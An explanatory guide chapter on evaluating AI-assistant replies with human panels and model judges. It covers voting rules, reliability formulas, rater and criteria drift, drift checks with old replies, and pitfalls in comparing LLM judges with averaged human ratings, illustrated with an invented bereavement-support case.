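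A team can also change the number of votes that decide a case. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of social media posts in African languages. Some posts had four annotators, and the label "hate" took priority if they split two to two. The manager could hold back any reply that two of the six find condescending. This makes sense if insulting a widow is worse than rewriting a harmless reply, but the seventy-four-year-old still could not hold back a reply unless somebody else agreed with her.

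### What averaging improves

Relying on one judge also makes results less repeatable. The formula from the pilot round for the reliability of an average, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, shows by how much. For *k* evaluators who each have a reliability of *r*, it is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* = .40, three evaluators give 1.2 / 1.8 = .67, and six give 2.4 / 3.0 = .80.

Suppose that single scores have a variance of 1, of which .40 comes from real differences between replies and .60 from the evaluators and chance. Averaging six scores for each reply leaves the .40 unchanged and divides the .60 by six, to .10. Real differences then account for .40 of a total variance of .50, or 80 per cent. The individual scores are still the same, so averaging makes the result more repeatable without making the evaluators agree more.

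In the school counselling ratings that Hallmen and André report, one expert's reliability was .53 and the reliability of four experts' average was .82. The formula also gives .82 (2.12 / 2.59). This confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, because analysts calculate both intraclass correlations from the same ratings, using equations that this formula links. To test the formula, the manager could average the scores of three evaluators, average those of the other three, and correlate the two sets of averages. If *r* is .40, the correlation should be about .67.

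Average ratings can appear reliable even when individual raters hardly agree. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions between AI systems. On four of the five scales, the reliability was only .20 to .26 for a single expert's ratings, but .79 to .84 for the averages. The formula for the reliability of an average gives those higher figures for about 15 experts, but only 8 to 10 rated each session. For panels of that size it gives .67 to .78, still far better than one expert.

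Averaging a few evaluators' ratings may not make them reliable enough. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the reliability of ratings for patient safety was .25 for one rater and .49 for the average of three. By the formula, reaching .80 would take 13 raters. A team in that position should probably find out why the raters differ before paying for ten more.

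The formula also assumes that the extra evaluators are of the same kind as the first ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of rating how aggressive a child is. If the raters are two trained students, a researcher can train more, but if they are the child's parents, there are no more to add. Similarly, only the widow who received a reply can report how it felt to her. If the company hired six more evaluators under forty, the average would become more repeatable, but the seventy-four-year-old's share of it would fall from a sixth to a twelfth.

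### Keeping disagreement visible

A mean of 3 can come from six scores of 3 or from three 1s and three 5s. The simplest way to show which happened is to publish all six scores beside the mean. For a larger panel, a count of how many people chose each score also works.

If a team has many evaluators, it can also report separate results for groups who tend to agree. Belay and colleagues form these groups without knowing anything about the annotators except their anonymous ID numbers:

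1. For each pair of annotators, they calculate Cohen's κ on the items both have labelled. (For items that can have several labels, they measure how far the two sets of labels overlap.)
2. They subtract the result from 1, so that people who agree have a small distance between them.
3. A clustering program groups annotators who are close together, usually into three groups.
4. The majority within each group decides that group's label for each item.

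For example, eleven people had labelled the sentiment of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, and the program sorted the labellers into groups of three, three and five.

Belay and colleagues then trained AI models on the groups' labels. They studied 40 datasets and compared grouped annotators with individual ones in 15 of them. In 11 of those 15, a set of models, one for each group, did better than a model trained on majority labels. However, they scored every model by how well it predicted the majority's label, so the experiment shows that grouping can help predict the majority, but doesn't show that grouping represents a minority better.

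A manager can use the groups without training a model, but the program will produce groups even if people differ only by chance. She should form the groups from half the replies and check that they still differ on the other half. She also needs to look at particular kinds of reply separately. The seventy-four-year-old agrees with her colleagues about nearly everything, so grouping people by a κ calculated over all replies would probably put her with those who see nothing wrong with the question about a younger helper.

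A written dissent records why an evaluator disagreed, which the numbers leave out. The record for that reply might read: "Passed, five to one. Dissent: it assumes from her age that she can't manage a form." Whoever approves the release can then weigh the objection. If the same dissent appears ten times in a month, the company has a good reason to ask more people in their seventies. Dissents should be short and optional, because evaluators may otherwise go along with the majority to avoid writing one.

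### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) gave developers a way to decide explicitly whose verdicts count. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a new comment. A developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance by gender, race and political affiliation. The program fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages.

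Eighteen moderators of online communities tried choosing juries, and the researchers could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-White members on their juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's annotators. These juries reached a different verdict from an ordinary classifier on about 14 per cent of comments. Those comments were more divisive, with two annotators disagreeing about them 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the rest.

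The choice of jury therefore matters most for disputed items, though changing the jury doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it.

Later studies disagree about how much demographic information helps predict someone's verdicts. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 from grouping annotators by one attribute, such as age, but its own results show a substantial benefit from combining several. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested, most clearly on safety ratings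 with low agreement.

So a company shouldn't assume that everyone the same age as a woman of seventy-four shares her views. It also can't use a predicted juror to find a fault unlike anything in the old labels. With a small panel, the manager can apply the main idea without a model by reserving two of the six seats for people over seventy. If two votes are enough to hold a reply back, those two members can do so without persuading anyone younger.

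### How standards move

These rules all assume that an evaluator's score of 3 means the same thing from one month to the next. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) studied changes in severity among people marking an English essay in England's national tests. Individual markers' accuracy varied significantly over time. Novices, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways, so a company can't prevent drift just by hiring experienced people.

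Drift can also make a panel look more reliable. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that both strict and lenient raters drifted towards average severity. This should increase agreement, but it also means that a strict rater's score for an essay depends partly on when she read it.

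Two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) marked whether contrasts in research papers, such as those built on "rather than", were annoying, a judgement much like the evaluators'. The researchers hid 80 repeated items among the rest, and one annotator gave the same label as before on 61 of them and the other on 67. The second annotator called 5.6 per cent of the items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0 per cent in the next, which was labelled on different days. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change happened between batches.

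The items appeared in random order, so this shift affected all kinds of paper alike, and comparisons between them were more reliable than the overall rates. This is another reason for the manager to mix replies from different versions of the assistant. If the evaluators scored the old version in March, became 0.4 points harsher and scored the new version in October, the new version would look 0.4 points worse even if its replies were just as good.

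Fast labeling is not a reliable warning sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but annotators spent about as long on posts they agreed about as on posts they disagreed about. All three annotators also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches. If the items are in random order, long runs can mean that an evaluator has stopped looking closely, so they are a good reason to check her work, but they don't prove there is a problem.

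### When a revised standard is an improvement

Standards also change because people learn from what they judge. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They watched nine professionals use a tool that helps people write automatic checks for AI outputs. The professionals needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria as they graded. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. For instance, two people had required every name the AI extracted from a text to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were.

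Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because new outputs keep raising new questions. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that responds to criteria drift by deriving criteria from the outputs themselves. It compares outputs that received the same score and outputs that received different scores. The criteria still have to combine into rules that cover every case, which is hard for a quality like condescension.

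People can become more certain of a new standard even when it is no better than the old one. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again. On average, they kept 65 per cent of their original labels for a technique, and they became more certain of their answers. Agreement between annotators rose from .319 to .327, which could easily be due to chance.

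There were some signs of improvement. Annotators often replaced a vague label with a more specific one, and an AI model identified techniques slightly better with 30 examples from the second round than with 30 from the first (.536 against .521 on a measure of overlap). But the same annotators had supplied the test's answers in the main round, so the later examples may have matched those answers better because both reflected the same settled habits, right or wrong.

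In the invented case, suppose that after 300 replies the evaluators begin to mark down "I'm so sorry for your loss" because they're tired of it. A grieving user reads the sentence only once, so the evaluators are no longer judging from her position, and their standard has become worse. Suppose instead they notice that the assistant gives older users fewer details than younger ones who ask the same question. This is a real fault, and they could only have noticed it by reading many replies.

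The manager can test a proposed change on 20 replies other than the ones that prompted it. The evaluators judge each reply by the old standard and the new one. Where the verdicts differ, bereaved readers say which is right, without knowing which standard produced it. The manager should decide whether to adopt the change before she knows which version of the assistant would benefit. The change to "most" proper nouns might have been sensible, but if a team relaxes its standard whenever a model fails to meet it, the ratings will no longer show when the model falls short.

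### A monthly check with old replies

One of Shankar's participants gave some outputs a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. An evaluator who knows which replies are repeats may also try to match the earlier grades, so the manager has to hide which ones are repeats.

1. She keeps a store of old replies with each evaluator's original scores. It covers the whole scale and leaves out memorable replies, such as the one to the retired nurse.
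2. Each month, she mixes 20 of them into an evaluator's live work, in random order. The evaluator should not have seen them for several weeks.
3. For each reply, she subtracts the old score from the new one.
4. She calculates the average difference and divides it by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number.
5. If the result is above 2 or below −2, she repeats the check with 20 other replies before acting.

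Suppose evaluator B's new scores for 20 replies average 0.4 points higher than her old ones, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average difference is 0.8 / √20, or 0.18, so the shift is 0.4 / 0.18 = 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a shift this large, in either direction, in fewer than 5% of checks. B seems to find replies more condescending than she used to, though the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.8 points.

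With six evaluators, however, at least one will set off a false alarm in about one month out of four, so the manager repeats the check. If the second 20 replies give the same average and standard deviation, the shift over all 40 is 3.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

The replies should not all come from one end of the scale, because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on a second reading. The manager should also look at the standard deviation of the shifts by itself. An evaluator whose scores rise by 2 points on half the replies and fall by 2 on the other half is contradicting herself, even though her average shift is zero. The manager should calculate each evaluator's shift separately, because a strict evaluator and a lenient one who move towards each other can leave the panel's average unchanged.

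### Retraining, re-rating and admitting newcomers

If only B's scoring has shifted, the manager should show her the replies whose scores changed most, beside the reference examples, and ask what she now notices in them. If B can't point to anything, she needs retraining and then another check on different replies. If she names a fault that her colleagues have missed, the manager should test it as a proposed change to the standard.

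If all six evaluators have shifted in the same direction, they may still agree with each other as much as ever, and the change will show only in their ratings of the old replies. Before retraining anyone, the manager should find out whether bereaved readers prefer the old ratings or the new ones. If they prefer the old ones, the whole panel should retrain with the reference examples.

If the new standard is better, the company should re-rate any old replies whose scores it still uses for version comparisons, model training or reference examples. The manager can begin by having a random sample re-rated. If scores for every kind of reply have shifted by about 0.4 points, she can adjust the old averages by that amount. If only scores for replies that praise the user have shifted, the evaluators need to re-rate all of those replies. The evaluators should not see the old scores, but the manager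 should keep a dated record of them.

Higher agreement after re-rating is weak evidence that the new scores are better. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at .678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own first ones. But the researchers had deliberately included texts with large initial disagreements, which would probably have shrunk anyway.

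A new evaluator should pass a qualifying test before her scores count. If she fails, the team can retrain her, but *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) favors clarifying the guidelines instead. The paper is about finding the names of diseases and chemicals in medical texts, where a clearer guideline can settle more cases than it could when evaluators judge condescension.

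The manager can use the same test to check the panel. She gives the newcomer some replies that the panel judged a year ago and some that it judged last month. A newcomer who matches neither set of verdicts needs more training. If the newcomer matches the old verdicts but not the recent ones, the panel may have drifted, and the manager should have its six members judge the old replies again before correcting the newcomer.

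## Passing the judgement to a model

The six evaluators in the invented case can judge a few hundred replies a week, but the assistant may write that many in a minute. The company would like a *model judge*, a language model that rates replies in place of a person, to apply the panel's standard to the rest. Like a newly hired evaluator, the model has to learn what the panel means by "condescending" and then pass a test on replies it has not seen. It is easy to make mistakes in this test, and they usually make the model look better than it is.

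### Four ways to give a model the standard

The manager can start by writing the question, the levels and any guidance into a prompt, which the model receives along with each reply. Anyone can read and criticise these instructions, and changing them takes a minute. But according to research cited in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026), a model uses its own notion of the concept where the instructions are vague, and adding detail corrects only a fraction of the resulting errors.

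She can also put the nine reference examples into the prompt, each with the user's message, the panel's labels and the reason. Example 4 split the panel three to three, so she should include that split, or the model will treat a borderline reply as settled.

Once the company has hundreds of rated replies, software can retrieve the few that most resemble each new reply and add only those to the prompt. In Chen and Zhang's test of precedents, this helped a language model even more than it helped people. Replies with similar wording can still differ in the way examples 1 and 8 do, so the manager should also label stored replies by circumstances, such as whether the user asked for a slower pace, and have the software match on those labels.

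Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Engineers train it further on the panel's past verdicts so that its own verdicts come closer to the panel's. This takes many verdicts, and nobody can read what the model has learned the way they could read instructions. If the standard changes, the engineers have to repeat the training.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared several of these methods on medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, using three openly available models. At first the models' scores had only about a third of the spread of human scores and correlated with them at .08. Rated examples in the prompt raised the correlation to .12. Fine-tuning raised it to .13 and made the spread slightly wider than the human one, but the models still ranked the answers very differently from people. The best result, .18, came from a fine-tuned model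 with human-rated examples in its prompt, though the researchers tried this combination on only one of the three models. Stretching the scores to fit the human scale did not produce the same gain. Examples in the prompt therefore seem worth trying before fine-tuning, though neither was nearly enough on this material.

### Two designs from 2026

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) wanted to know whether a chatbot told to be sarcastic or cold would stay that way through a hundred turns of conversation. They needed a judge for 90,000 replies. Five people first rated 36 replies on qualities such as harm, empathic language and how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and wrote a short reason for each rating. For every new reply, software then retrieved three of the 36 based on the chatbot's assigned persona, the subject and the stage of the conversation. The judge's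 prompt included each person's ratings and reasons for those three.

This would suit the bereavement case, because the judge would see that one evaluator gave a reply 5 when the others gave it 1 or 2, and why. But it would still return a single score, so the manager would have to ask it separately whether anyone on the panel was likely to object.

On fresh replies, the judge's scores correlated with the five people's average scores at .88 or higher for four qualities, but at only .54 for how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The high correlations warrant some caution because sarcastic and cold replies differ so much that most readers could tell them apart. The software also matched examples by persona, so the judge could have done fairly well by copying the usual ratings for a sarcastic reply. The manager should not let software match examples by the version of the assistant, because the retrieved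 ratings would then indicate each version's likely score.

Kocielnik and colleagues chose examples by looking for the judge's mistakes. They studied what surgeons say to trainees during operations, and had GPT-4o rate 4,210 remarks from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including clarity, urgency and timeliness. They corrected the judge as follows:

1. Two people with surgical knowledge rated 30 remarks separately, without seeing the model's scores.
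2. They discussed remarks on which they differed by two points or more.
3. If both had independently given a remark the same score and the model had given another, the remark went into the model's instructions as an example. Each described point on the scale could gain up to two.
4. The two people and the model rated 30 new remarks.

This method uses the limited space in a prompt for cases the model gets wrong, and relies only on verdicts that two people reached separately. In the invented case, if the model passed the treasure hunt reply, that reply would go into the prompt. On the new remarks, weighted κ between the model and the average of the two people ranged from .54 for timeliness to .79 for actionability. These figures cover only the judge that had the extra examples, so they don't show how much the examples helped.

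If every example added to the prompt shows condescension that the model missed, the model may overcorrect and find condescension where there is none. The manager should also add some considerate replies that the model wrongly marked as condescending, such as the one to the retired nurse.

### Agreement among models

A company could run five different models and trust their verdict when they agree. This works only if the models agree for the same reasons people do. Mukherjee and colleagues tested that on 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation for each kind of rater pair.

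| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | .474 | .357 | .364 |
| Two models | .530 | .356 | .349 |
| A model and a person | .418 | .207 | .239 |
| Model with person, as a share of two people | 88% | 58% | 66% |

Task quality meant meeting requirements that a rater could check. Mukherjee and colleagues classed the other two criteria, language and hallucinations, as subjective. It is surprising to call hallucinations subjective, since they are invented facts, but people agreed on them barely more than on language.

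The figures for linguistic acceptability show why agreement among models can mislead. Two models correlated at about .36, as did two people, so the models' scores were not simply noisier. If models and people had been responding to the same thing, a model and a person should also have correlated at about .36. They correlated at .21, so the models must have shared something that people did not. The gap varied greatly by language, from .227 in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu. It was wider still when judges picked the better of two pieces of medical advice, where κ was .445 between models and .128 between models and people.

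*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* describes similar findings from two studies of marking. In one, 11 models marking short answers agreed with each other more than human markers did. In the other, four models agreed with each other much more than with people.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked at which judgements models get wrong together. They had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories and found 1,580 associations between characteristics that appeared together unusually often, such as being Jewish and working in finance. The 23 models and 247 people in the UK then rated from 1 to 5 whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each one. The average human and average model ratings had a rank correlation of .62, which is modest given that averaging had removed much of the random error from both sets of ratings.

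Model families differed considerably in harshness, with Google's models more lenient and most of OpenAI's harsher. A company can correct for that by adjusting each model's average rating, as it would for a strict evaluator. But after Le Jeune and colleagues made this adjustment, the families still tended to misjudge the same subjects. On average, models rated stereotypes about age, income, education and religion as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful, though the differences were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Adding more models would not remove these errors, because the families tended to share them.

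The panel in the invented case already has a blind spot about age. On the question about a younger helper, a model judge may well side with the seventy-four-year-old evaluator's colleagues, and five model judges may do so unanimously. Le Jeune and colleagues also found that education, employment and income were prominent both in the harmful stereotypes that models wrote and in those whose harm the models underrated. If condescension follows the same pattern, a model judge will be least useful for judging the faults that models commit most often.

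Combining models can still help if their errors differ. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* cites a study in which using several models did not by itself improve annotation, but pairing two models with opposite biases did.

### Nine models on a hate-speech scale

A judge can also agree well with people about the order of items but use the scale differently. Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. Thousands of people had already answered the same questions. Using the many-facet Rasch model, which separates a comment's hatefulness from a rater's severity, they calculated one set of scores from the models' answers and another from the people's. The two sets had a rank correlation of .916 over 5,990 comments. A high correlation was likely because each score combined ten questions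 and several raters, and the comments ranged from supportive to murderous. Still, a company that only wanted to sort comments by hatefulness could have used either set.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared severity by placing the models on the human scale, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. Lower severity means that a rater calls comments hateful more readily. All nine models were below the median person, from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Where GPT-5.4 was equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, Llama would choose the more hateful one 75 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to call comments hateful less readily, which put them closer to people.

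One correction for severity would not have been enough, because the models were lenient on some questions and harsh on others. They were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but slow to call it dehumanising or say that it called for violence or genocide. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. Of the people who rated it, 65 per cent called it dehumanising, compared with 22 per cent of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally and apply the hate speech label to any negative remark near the name of a group, perhaps because of their safety training.

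The models also had trouble with the rating scale. Most questions offered five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each step up should require a more hateful comment than the last. The models' steps were out of order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, as people's were for genocide. When steps are out of order, at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. Yet Krippendorff's α on the violence question was higher among the models (.758) than among people (.697). Raters who all avoid the same answer can still agree with one another, so a high α doesn't rule out this problem.

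Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first. Most models then became less likely to call comments hateful, although the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. All nine were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their own overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. The manager can run similar checks by changing the order of the levels in the prompt, or by comparing the judge's errors on replies to older and younger users.

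### Comparing the judge with a person

When a company tests a judge, it often correlates the judge's scores with the average of several people's scores, then compares that correlation with the one between two individual people's scores. This comparison favors the judge, because an average contains less random error than one person's scores.

The size of the advantage follows from a short formula. Let *r* be the judge's correlation with each of *n* people, and *h* the correlation between any two of them. If all the people's scores are equally spread out, the judge's correlation with their average is:

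r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)h)

For task quality in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, *r* was .418 and *h* was .474. With three people, the formula gives the judge a correlation with their average of .418 × 1.732 / √1.948 = .52. This should be compared with .59, the correlation a fourth person would have with that average if they agreed with the other three as well as the three agree among themselves. A company that compared .52 with .474 instead would conclude that the judge had outperformed the people, although it agrees with each of them less than they agree with one another.

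A like-for-like test doesn't need the formula. The manager sets one person's scores aside, averages the others', and correlates both the judge and the person she set aside with that average. She repeats this for each person. When Mukherjee and colleagues did this, the judges reached about .49 on task quality and the people about .55. On linguistic acceptability the figures were .25 and .43, and on hallucinations .29 and .44. (The paper reports these results as angles, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle.)

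A reader of the surgical study could easily make the mistake. On four of the six qualities, κ between the model and the average of the two people was higher than κ between the two people. For clarity it was .75 against .67. If we treat weighted κ as a correlation and remove the advantage of the average, the model leads by less than .02 on two of those four qualities and trails slightly on the other two. With only 30 remarks, none of these differences means much. Sachdeva and Boudol similarly report each model's κ with the median human answer. Even with that advantage, average κ on the overall hate-speech question was .70, while α among the models was .86. In the study by Reani and colleagues, the judge's correlation with the five-person average for humanlikeness was .54, lower than the .67 between two people.

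*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the like-for-like comparison into a formal procedure. The test leaves out one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both. The model wins against the person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus a margin, which the team sets in advance to reflect how much cheaper the model is. The test repeats this for every annotator, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

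Suppose the manager leaves out evaluator A and finds that the model's judgement is at least as close to the other five evaluators' as A's is on 72 per cent of replies, while A's is at least as close as the model's on 75 per cent. The model is 3 points behind, within a margin of 10, so it can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. That is reasonable as long as the company says so. With 100 replies, though, the result could easily be luck, and the manager would need at least 400 to be fairly confident.

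Passing the test is less reassuring when one evaluator notices a problem the others miss. On replies that include the question about a younger helper, a model that always answers "not condescending" will agree with the five younger evaluators more than the seventy-four-year-old does. It will score better than her because it makes the same mistake they do, so the manager should also run the comparison separately for kinds of reply on which an evaluator has written a dissent.

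*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* applied the test to 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. Models passed it on 90 of the 103 marking criteria. But the researchers had tried 523 combinations of model and prompt, so the best one will owe part of its success to luck. A company should choose its prompt on one set of replies and test it on another. The paper still recommends checking models against human ratings.

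### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

A model judge can mathematically agree with people more than people agree with one another, though some people say it cannot. Two people's scores both contain random error, and both errors lower the correlation between them. If the three raters' differences on task quality were only random error, a judge that always gave the correct score would correlate with each of them at √.474, or .69, well above their .474 with one another.

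Models have passed the human level, but only on task quality. In the like-for-like test, a person reached a correlation of .55, while the best of the five models and the average pair of models each reached .57. All five models together reached .63. These gains are modest, because the best of five probably benefited from chance, and an average of five models has an advantage over one person. By the formula for averages, the average of two people would have correlated with the average of two others at about .64.

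On the two subjective criteria, neither the best model nor all five together matched one person. Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that an unlimited number of similar models would score .40 on linguistic acceptability, compared with .43 for one person. On hallucinations, the figures were .43 and .44, too close to count as a failure. Adding models cancels out their separate errors but can't make up for a standard they all lack.

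Using the panel as the reference has another limit. If a judge correctly flags a fault that all six evaluators miss, the test will count its verdict as an error. Human ratings can also be biased by things other than the output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. After three tasks, those who had read the flattering description still had a somewhat higher opinion of their model than those who had read the unflattering one, controlling for which model they actually used. The quality of their work depended only on the actual model. Participants were judging a whole model rather than single replies, but the result is another reason to keep hiding the assistant's version from evaluators.

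To find out whether a judge is better than the panel, the manager needs evidence from outside the panel. She can show bereaved readers replies that the panel and the judge disagree about, as she would to test a proposed change to the standard. If the readers usually agree with the judge, the company should correct its examples before it corrects the model.

### What to leave with people

A judge that passes these tests can take over the clear cases, which are most of the traffic. People should keep judging the kinds of reply that have split the panel or drawn repeated dissent. The company has not settled the right verdict on these, and a model's consistent scores would obscure that.

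People should also judge borderline replies, at least those near the line for release, where differences in severity matter most. The manager can find many of them by running two different models and sending people the replies on which the models disagree. She can't assume the models are right about the rest, since they can agree and both be wrong.

Replies unlike anything in the reference set are another risk. A new version of the assistant may have faults that nobody has judged before, as the GPT-4o update did. For the first weeks after a release, evaluators should themselves read a larger share of the replies and write down anything that seems wrong, even if they can't yet name it.

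People also need to check a random sample of the replies that the judge has passed. If it passes 9,000 replies in a week and evaluators read 100 of them and find none condescending, about 3 per cent of the 9,000, or 270 replies, could still be condescending. The evaluators should give their verdicts before they see the judge's, so that they don't defer to it.

The company must repeat the whole test if it changes the model behind the judge. Kocielnik and colleagues gave their finished instructions to two other models, whose scores agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's, at an average κ of .53 and .60. GPT-4o's own scores agreed almost perfectly when it rated the same remarks twice, but that consistency does not show that another model would give the same scores.
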